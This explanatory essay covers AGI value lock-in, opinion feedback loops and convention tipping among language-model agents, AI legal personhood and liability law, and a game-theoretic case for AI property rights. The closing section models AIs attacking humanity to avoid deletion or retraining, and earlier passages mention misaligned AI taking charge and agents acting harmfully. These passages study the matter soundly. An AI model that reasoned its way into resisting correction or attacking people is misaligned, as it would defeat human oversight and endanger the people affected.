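Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century might settle the very long-term future, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) he conceded that no in-depth technical report supported the idea of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supplied one in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The full text (Forethought, 2023) goes through the reasons past regimes ended and how digital minds might remove each one.

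| Cause | Past example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | AI rulers or judges that do not age |
| Drifting values | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Stored goals and regular tests of loyalty |
| Revolt | Soldiers and police joined coups or let them happen | AI systems that stay loyal in these jobs |
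| Rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A single dominant power |

A permanent regime would need all four remedies, because a ruler who never aged could still lose a war or face a coup. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

### Storing values for a billion years

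Writing preserves values badly because it doesn't address every situation. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A regime with AGI could store whole minds that understood its goals, and question them whenever a new problem came up.

Stored data decays, since radiation and faulty parts occasionally flip a bit, a single 0 or 1. A standard remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority's value. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping on a given day. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip on the same day:

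3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of an error falls from 1% to 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must flip, and the chance is about 0.001%.

Finnveden worked through a realistic case in a forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*. The regime wants to keep a petabyte (8 million billion bits) for a billion years, and each bit has a daily chance of flipping of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, a typical rate for computer memory. If the regime resets the copies once a day, the results are roughly as follows:

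| Copies of each bit | Chance that the stored value of a bit ever flips | Wrong bits to expect in the petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | About half |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 80 billion billion | 0.0001 |

With five copies, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving. An earthquake could still destroy a site, so Finnveden adds backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day and the regime replaces a failed site within a day, the chance that all five ever fail together is about 0.04%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times the original storage.

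Trammell objected in the same discussion that a civilisation using 96% of its storage for backups might lose out to a less careful one. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the decision-makers, would need this much protection.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. If a faulty update reaches every copy, the copies will agree unanimously on the wrong answer.

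### Keeping the same interpretation

A perfectly preserved file does not guarantee that behaviour stays the same. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. New situations also raise questions the file does not answer. For example, a constitution that requires democratic decisions might not settle whether, a thousand years later, elections can be replaced with brain scans that reveal what people want.

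Finnveden and colleagues would start several fresh copies of the original AI judge, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them discuss the question. Other AI systems would follow the ruling. Supervisors would test these systems and often reset them to an earlier state, much as Wang and colleagues proposed for closed AI societies. This could be a serious wrong if the systems had moral status.

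In the forum discussion, Wei Dai raised the harder problem that all the copies may share a flaw in their reasoning and accept the same bad argument. The society would then pursue something its founders never wanted while believing it was faithful to them. Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions. A regime could also forbid nearly all its AI systems from thinking about ethics or philosophy, though Finnveden called this a bad idea. It would make the values more stable by making mistakes in them harder to find.

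### Loyal enforcers and missing rivals

A coup usually needs soldiers or police who are willing to change sides. AI systems that shared the regime's goals would not change sides, and they could do every job the regime depended on, so a strike would not threaten it either. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that a rich AI economy could supply one loyal AI to watch each person. They think much less control would probably be enough, such as preventing anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, establishing a rival power or escaping into space.

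All of this assumes that the regime can align its AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues think this is achievable with enough time, because a dominant regime would need only human-level AI and could ban any less safe competitor. If nobody solves alignment in time, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, but they do not examine whether it could make its own values permanent. Their argument is therefore mostly about people using an AI society to preserve values that people chose. Agents that had chosen their own values could store them just as easily, but would still have to ensure that their successors shared them.

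The argument also assumes that one institution already dominates the world. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that any single power will do this while keeping its values stable. Even if one did, he expects competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years, but that would be too late to help anyone living under a bad regime before then.

A regime might not need to rule the world to make its values permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that one country could lock in its own rules, or that two could sign a treaty and give AI systems the power to enforce it. If advanced technology made defence much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely.

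Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a regime could store its values and protect itself from outsiders, but less confident that it could keep the goals of its AI systems stable. They make almost no claim about whether anyone will build such a regime.

### From ten years to a million

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20 years, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

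A simple calculation shows why doubling matters. Suppose each attempt to hold on to power has a 90% chance of success. A regime that secures ten years at a time must succeed 1,000 times in a row to last 10,000 years, which is practically impossible. A regime that doubles the period each time needs only ten successes:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

To last a million years, the regime needs 17 successful attempts, and its chance of lasting that long is still about 17%. But the chance of survival falls towards zero over longer periods. To have a real prospect of lasting forever, the regime must also make each attempt safer than the one before.

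MacAskill thinks an AI society could make its values permanent. Future rulers might be able to design new people and AI systems that approve of the regime, leaving nobody to rebel. MacAskill's personal estimate is that uncertainty about the value of the long-term future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This assumes that AGI arrives soon and speeds up technology enormously.

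### A loop between people and chatbots

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn from what those people write next. Users treat the model as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice.

Their formal model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new but imprecise measurement. The adviser combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. The group fails to reach the truth if

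(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Old beliefs then gain strength faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, and the group eventually finds the correct number.

The theorem does not establish how wrong the group will be. Above the threshold, the earliest measurements keep most of their influence. If 100 users begin with measurements that err in different directions, their shared answer could be very close to the truth. The loop does more damage when the early evidence misleads everyone in the same way. Having many users does not guarantee lock-in either, because people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows.

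To see how this might work with opinions, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model. In each round, an "authority" running on the same model read everyone's views and announced a summary, and the simulated people then updated their own views. The four topics came from a debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. But the agents received no new evidence, and their instructions told them how much to trust the authority. The simulation shows how opinions could converge under those conditions, but it didn't test whether evidence could later change them.

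The researchers also analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The evidence for the loop is that the trend in variety turned downwards after the site switched to a newer version of a model, in all three switches the researchers could study.

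Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time as the models. Users may also have started asking about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them. Even a clear decline in variety over one year would be weak evidence that the loss was permanent.

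### How a group of models agrees on a word

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a version of Steels's naming game with no human participants. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of only its last five interactions and no information that it belonged to a group.

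With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a single letter. No agent had an incentive to coordinate with the whole group, so the shared convention came entirely from pairs trying to match.

Some letters won more often than others, even when the agents had no preference at the start. In one test with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first interaction, 49% in their second and 56% in their third. After one pair of failed matches, they chose M 85% of the time, but after the same pair with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Each successful match on M made the agents more likely to choose it again, and the small difference grew until M usually won.

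This collective bias is a problem for the plan to have copies of an AI judge discuss and vote, because it appeared only after the agents started interacting. Copies that reached their verdicts separately would avoid this particular bias.

### How a minority overturns the agreement

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. With Llama 3.1, groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it even without these added agents.

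Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that the models were repeating what they had read. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game, and many predicted that the players would converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models believed they were facing one opponent. Sticking with the first successful letter is sensible against one opponent, but in a large group it would leave different pairs using different letters. Remembering published research also does not explain why one model abandons a letter that everyone is using. The reply is convincing about the bias and the switches but less so about the agreement itself, which is unsurprising for models that know the game.

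Later experiments suggest that stability depends even more on circumstances. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair of conventions where a committed 3% could move the group in one direction, but moving it back took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible to make directly, however many agents pushed for them, but could be made through a third convention. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used recorded probabilities from four models to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. On the most unequal network, where a few agents had many contacts, a randomly placed minority typically needed 16% of the population to overturn a convention. A few conventions collapsed without any opposition, and a few others gave way only when every agent had joined the other side.

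A society of agents can therefore look settled and still be easy to change, and resistance to one alternative is weak evidence of resistance to another. But the agents in these experiments had short memories, no stake in which letter won and no way to punish dissent, whereas the regime that Finnveden and colleagues describe would look for a committed minority and remove it. The experiments are better evidence about habits agents pick up from one another than about enforced laws. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable.

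### Which values, and who could change them

How bad it would be for an AI society to make its values permanent depends on what those values are. A cruel dictatorship that never ended would be among the worst outcomes imaginable. MacAskill thinks people who seize dictatorial power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic.

Locking in the ordinary values of the day looks less dangerous, and it could happen without a dictator. Parents who could choose their children's moral views, and companies that choose their AI systems' preferences, might pass on what most people already believed. MacAskill suspects that moral progress depends partly on new generations who see things differently. If he is right, passing on existing views in this way could stop that progress.

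A society could use the same tools to deliberately protect a good constitution. It might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, since a single use could be enough, and basic rights that no majority could remove. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from locking in something worse. But people with opposing values can all reason this way. MacAskill points out that a liberal may think it reckless to risk a future fascist takeover, and a fascist may think the same about liberal democracy.

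Founders make mistakes they cannot see, which is the best reason to keep their decisions reversible. The US Constitution of 1787 protected the import of slaves and barred any amendment on the subject before 1808. When that protection expired, Congress banned the trade. An AI system that enforced the founders' exact views indefinitely might still protect the trade today.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is more attractive than fixing the values themselves, although a single vote can also be irreversible, as when agents in Emergence World deleted a member of their town. The compromise also works only if the voters could decide differently. A government that designed its citizens to approve of it could hold free elections forever without risk of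 losing. A constitution for such a society would need to limit who can shape the voters as well as what the voters can amend. It could also give strong powers an expiry date, so that rulers who had secured ten years would need fresh consent before securing the next 20.

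## Legal personhood for AI in Europe's 2017 proposal, company law and American bans

Courts will have to decide who pays when an AI system injures someone, long before anyone writes a constitution for an AI society. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. The European Union dropped the idea. An American law professor had already argued that software could run a company with no people in it. Since 2022 several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, while Delaware is considering a new kind of company for AI agents to manage.

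### Who pays when nobody is at fault

Suppose a delivery robot that learns its own routes takes a shortcut through a market and knocks down a pedestrian. The owner followed the instructions, and nobody at the manufacturer programmed the shortcut or could have predicted it. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, addressed cases like this. Under the rules of the time, the pedestrian could try to trace the accident to a person who should have foreseen and avoided it, or sue the manufacturer and prove that a defect in the robot caused the injury. Parliament thought that neither route would be enough once robots learned from their own experience.

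The gap was narrower than this suggests, because the same resolution acknowledged that the law could hold manufacturers, owners or users strictly liable, even if they were not at fault. The pedestrian would then have to prove only that the robot's harmful behaviour caused the injury. The unpredictability of robots is therefore at least as good a reason for strict liability as for creating a new kind of legal person.

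### How an electronic person would have worked

Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study six options:

- Producers or owners of some kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do.
- A compensation fund would pay when the insurance did not.
- Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund could have limited liability.
- There could be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, with one-off or regular contributions.
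- A public register would link each robot to its fund and show who had contributed and how much the fund could pay.
- In the long run, the most sophisticated robots could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

With all six options in place, the pedestrian could look up the robot's registration number and claim against the robot itself, but the money would still come from the people who had paid into the insurance and the fund. Suppose the injury costs €200,000, and the insurance and the fund together pay €150,000. Whether the pedestrian can recover the other €50,000 from the manufacturer depends on the third option, limited liability, not on whether the robot is a person. The insurance, fund and register would also work without the sixth option, personhood.

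Parliament also said that, at least for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. Its definition of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", so it may not have covered agents that exist only as software, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### The open letter and what Europe did instead

CMS's *Do robots have rights?* gives the vote as 396 to 123, while a summary on the European Parliament's website gives it as 451 to 138. Either way, the large majority voted for a long list of recommendations, so the result does not show how many members supported electronic personhood.

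Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission against the idea in 2018, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed, and UP' Magazine later counted 220 signatories. They wrote that science fiction had distorted Parliament's picture of robots, and that legal personality for a robot could breach human rights law. They also objected that a robot, unlike a company, would have no people to represent and direct it. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) highlights a more practical complaint, that personhood would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

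The human rights objection is weaker than the complaint about manufacturers. Parliament had proposed a duty to pay for damage, and a company can have such a duty without a right to marry or vote. Limited liability for manufacturers, however, was one of the six options.

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that they were unnecessary for liability, and Parliament agreed in 2020. The EU instead rewrote its rules on defective products. The new directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold, and they can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. An injured person still has to sue a company, but has a much better chance of winning. The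 Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had suggested another route in 2014. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves in an "operating agreement". The argument has four steps:

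1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program, and the computers and money it needs, to the company.
4. The person resigns, and the company carries on with no members.

The program never becomes a legal person. The company owns the property and signs the contracts, but the program makes all the company's decisions, so the practical effect is similar to legal personhood for the program.

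Lawyers mainly dispute the fourth step. Under a model statute that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because it is not on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), rejects the claim that LLC law already allows AI personhood in this way. A judge could well agree with Scherer, because legislators wrote these statutes for businesses with owners and gave no sign of wanting ownerless ones. But even if the fourth step fails, two LLCs might avoid dissolution by each becoming the other's only member, which would leave both without a human member.

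According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC by itself because the process has too many "human touches". This problem does not affect Bayern's argument, in which a person sets up the company before leaving it.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that algorithms could run companies, but warned that such companies would be most successful in crime, because a program can't be imprisoned and can copy itself into new companies. LoPucki also doubted that states would stop this, because they compete to register companies. One permissive state could be enough, since a company registered in one state can generally do business in the others. Still, registering a company creates a public record, which might deter criminals, and the person who set it up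 could be prosecuted if investigators found them.

Some states have moved towards allowing such companies by passing laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO's rules run as programs on a blockchain, and its members usually vote with digital tokens. Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO register as an LLC "managed" by an algorithm. The original version required that people be able to update the programs, and it dissolved any DAO that took no action for a year. These laws allow software to manage an organisation, but they were written for groups that have members.

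### Delaware's AI-run company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) go further in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They want Delaware to create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which an AI agent would manage from day to day. It could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry on the plan, so neither author is a neutral judge of it.

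Unlike Bayern's company, an AIC would always have one member, who would have to keep it adequately funded. Beyond this funding, the member would not owe the AIC's debts unless it had used the AIC for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. AICs would exist only in a 30-month trial under a committee of officials, lawyers and AI experts. They would have to log their activities and tell customers that they were part of a test, and they could not run banks. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a June draft, would also require applicants to swear that they can terminate the agent.

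The draft admits only entities to the trial, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member could be a person or an entity. The member would therefore often be a company with limited liability of its own. If the AIC had too little money and the member had to pay a victim, the member might have little money too. The draft also exempts the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which makes it harder to challenge a decision to admit a risky applicant.

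In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the plan aims to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. In the same report, the law professor David Hoffman calls the plan "a solution in search of a problem", and another law professor, Christopher Bruner, sees no overall strategy for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has written to Delaware's governor objecting that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors.

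Supporters argue that without the bill, AI-run business will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. But companies that want to avoid courts could still go offshore, and honest ones can already use agents through an ordinary LLC. The benefit to the public therefore depends largely on how much money counts as adequate. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

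### What the bans forbid

The state laws and bills differ more than the word "ban" suggests.

| State | What the text does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's statutes, without forbidding personhood outright | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise personhood in AI and ten other categories | Law since May 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
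| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state code | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would have declared that AI systems are not persons | Passed the House, then stalled in the Senate in 2026 |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood, marriage, property and company office | Three committee hearings, the last in November 2025, and no recorded vote as of August 2026 |

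Idaho's ban, set out in the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), is two sentences long. The second sentence protects the personhood of companies and other bodies that the state recognised before July 2022 (Idaho Statutes, *Personhood Status*). The ban does not mention who may manage a company, so an LLC run by software could argue that the company is the person and the software is only its manager. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates.

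Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars legal personhood for AI, as well as for land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or another kind of person, such as a company. Utah's courts therefore could not recognise an electronic person that owed compensation, even if it had no rights that people value. But Utah passed a law recognising DAOs a year earlier, so it accepts some organisations that rely heavily on software.

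Ohio's bill goes furthest towards closing the company route. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager would be void, and an AI system could not own anything. Its owner or user would be responsible for the harm it caused, and its developer could be liable for defects. But a company could still put its AI in a subsidiary with little money, and would be protected from the subsidiary's debts unless the victim could show, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists TechNet, a technology industry group, as an opponent. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends on 31 December.

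Tennessee's bill became law in April, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states that prohibit AI personhood. That matches the four laws in the table only if a definition that excludes AI counts as a prohibition.

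### Why legislators wanted them

Many of these bills were not mainly about AI. Liebman describes the Idaho and Utah laws as a backlash against campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. The Regulatory Review notes that Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. It also notes that the Washington, Missouri and South Carolina bills share a list of 11 categories copied from Utah's law. The sponsor of Utah's law said it identified personhood with "a human being, and that's it", but companies in Utah are still legal persons.

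The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Republican Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for a car crash or for harm to a child who talks to a chatbot, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). After the bill stalled, Maynard told HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) that some of the ideas might return. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Democrat in Kentucky also planned a bill to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

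One of the two main objections to the bans is that they are vague. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce told a hearing in March that unclear definitions in the state's bill could invite lawsuits against AI developers, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. The other objection is that the laws have no expiry date and require no scientific review. The Regulatory Review says this closes the question permanently, which is an exaggeration because legislatures can repeal their own statutes. Its proposal to make such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them would still be useful, particularly for laws that declare AI nonsentient, since a state can make companies pay for harm their software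 causes without deciding whether the software is sentient.

### Whether personhood would protect the makers

In *Of, for, and by the people*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) argue against creating electronic persons because people would use them as liability shields. A manufacturer could give a robot a small fund and make the robot legally responsible for any harm, so that victims could claim only against the fund. The robot might also escape real accountability, because it may have nothing to lose and no fear of punishment.

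They point to the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to steady the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and its creditors sued the member states. The British courts held that the council was a separate legal person, so its debts were not the states' debts. The creditors would have lost whether or not the states had planned this. An electronic person could have the same effect even if its makers had set it up in good faith.

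Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reply that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide. A society could make an AI agent answerable for its contracts, so that courts could sanction it, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it was conscious. Similarly, under maritime law a court can seize a ship to pay a claim, even if its owner is abroad, without treating the ship as having dignity.

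Bryson and colleagues also accept that personhood can be divided, so the dispute is about which parts would be useful. Even a duty to pay damages carries a risk, because the agent must hold money to pay them. If the agent's fund also limits what its owner owes, it shields the owner from further claims. The safest set of rights and duties would therefore let victims claim against the fund and still sue the agent's owner and maker for the rest. This answers the main objection, but it also gives companies much less reason to want their agents to be persons.

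The bans are also ambiguous under the bundle view. Utah's definition refers to "the legal rights and obligations" of a person, which could mean all of them or any one of them. North Dakota's original bill would have avoided this ambiguity by also forbidding "any right personhood entails", but legislators removed that prohibition before passing the bill.

### When a group causes the harm

Liability shields are more dangerous when one owner has many agents. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them and give each one little money. The entities may also all run on the same model and fail together.

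Suppose a business consists of 1,000 AI entities with $10,000 each, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing $100,000 of harm. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year:

10 × $100,000 = $1 million of harm

The ten have only $100,000 between them. If the law made all 1,000 share their debts, their combined $10 million would easily cover it. Now suppose instead that one defect in the shared model has a 1% chance per year of making them all fail at once. The average harm is still $1 million a year, but when the defect strikes, the harm is

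1,000 × $100,000 = $100 million

and even the combined fund covers only a tenth of it. Rules on minimum capital may not help. Insurance regulators in Europe require enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years. If the defect had a 0.4% chance of striking, a similar rule might require no money for it at all. Zucca would add up liability across all the entities under common control, and make developers pay for harm from defects in their models and hold capital for the purpose.

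This deals with copies that share a fault, but a group can also cause harm even when no member is faulty. In the earlier lift example, none of the four agents had the job of checking the brake. Suppose the lift then falls and injures a passenger, at a cost of $400,000.

If the manager's company ran all four agents, Bryson and colleagues' argument applies directly. The passenger can sue the company, which has money, for the failure of its repair system without showing which agent went wrong. If each agent were a separate legal person, the company could blame the agents, which would have little money and a good defence, since each could show that it had done its assigned job.

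The case is harder if the agents belong to four firms and met in an online marketplace. Ohio's bill would make the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible, but it doesn't specify how several owners should divide the cost. The bill defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that an AI system's creators did not specifically program, but it doesn't use the term outside that definition.

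Treating legal personhood as a divisible bundle is more useful here. The marketplace could require each firm to pay a deposit before its agent joined a job, and the law could let victims sue the group as a unit. American courts have already done something like this without a special statute. In 2023 a federal court held that Ooki DAO, which had never registered as a company, was an association that regulators could sue, and fined it about $640,000. But Ooki DAO had token holders who voted, whereas a team of agents may exist for only an hour.

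The law could also get much the same result without making the group a person. If a court held all four firms liable under joint and several liability, the passenger could collect the full $400,000 from any one of them. If the firms were equally responsible, the one that paid could claim $100,000 from each of the others. Each firm would have a reason to check which agents its agent worked with, though a firm that played a minor part could end up paying the shares of firms that had gone bankrupt.

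Neither a deposit nor a register would have covered the 1,200 OpenAI agents, because nobody knew that they had formed a group. It is also unclear whether the legal person would have been the model, each running copy, or a group whose members and leader kept changing. Hoel and Aguirre argue that this swarm-like quality makes current AI systems even less suitable for the kind of personhood people have. The uncertainty matters less for liability, because all the agents were OpenAI's and a court could consider whether the company was liable.

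If an agent funds itself, as Automaton's are meant to, and its creator is anonymous, a victim could have nobody to sue except the agent. Being able to sue it would help only if its wallet held money that a court could seize. To prevent this problem, Hoel and Aguirre would require every AI system to be registered and under the control of a natural person, but anonymous creators are the least likely to comply.

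## The proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights for human safety

Bryson and colleagues feared that companies would use legal personhood for AI to avoid paying for the harm it does. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give AI systems some of the rights that companies have because, they argue, an AI that can earn money, own things and sue would have less reason to attack people. The argument, which has circulated since 2024, does not depend on whether AI is conscious. But it holds only if the AI gains more from peaceful trade than from fighting, which is uncertain for the most capable systems.

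### Why each side would attack

The argument applies to AIs whose goals partly conflict with people's and that can plan around what others will do. They must also be moderately powerful, so that they might win a fight with humanity but might also lose. People can switch off a weaker AI, while one that could defeat humanity without risk would have no reason to care about the law.

At present an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the courts would side with the company, so the AI may expect conflict with humans in general, not just the company.

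Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In their table, the AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 3,000 by ignoring humans and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Each side therefore ends up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

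Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't deter them from attacking, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A peace treaty doesn't deter them either, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500 (a figure chosen here for illustration), peace would be possible without any new rights. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) states the condition in general terms, finding that conflict is the only equilibrium if confrontation is worth at least as much to the AI as peace. On this view, rights can prevent a war only if they make peace valuable enough.

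### What trade changes

Courts can enforce small bargains between people and AIs, though not a peace treaty. Suppose a person offers an AI computing time in return for a vaccine design. If neither can sue, whoever receives their half first does best by keeping it and giving nothing back, so the two may never trade. Contract rights solve this by letting the injured party sue. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. And it needs the right to sue over deliberate harm, or people could force it to work by threatening it.

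In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. That is tiny compared with 5,000, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained

1,667 × 3 = 5,001

and the table becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With these rights, AIs that expect humans to trade do better by trading too. But AIs that expect an attack still do better by attacking, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up work they could have taken by force, which would be good evidence that they meant to keep trading.

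The model leaves out the possibility that trade might stop. Salib and Goldstein write that valuing future gains less than present ones would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this isn't always true. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that there will never be another. (This figure and the next two are illustrations, not theirs.) The expected total is then

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

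and attacking is worth more, however patient the two sides are. Trade is worth more only if the chance is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that is roughly a 20% chance per year. If each trade were worth more, peace could survive a greater risk, so a lot depends on how valuable trade with people would really be.

The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if the attack wiped out its earlier earnings. A real attacker could keep much of them. An AI that has already traded for ten years therefore has no extra reason to stay peaceful unless it expects enough trade in future.

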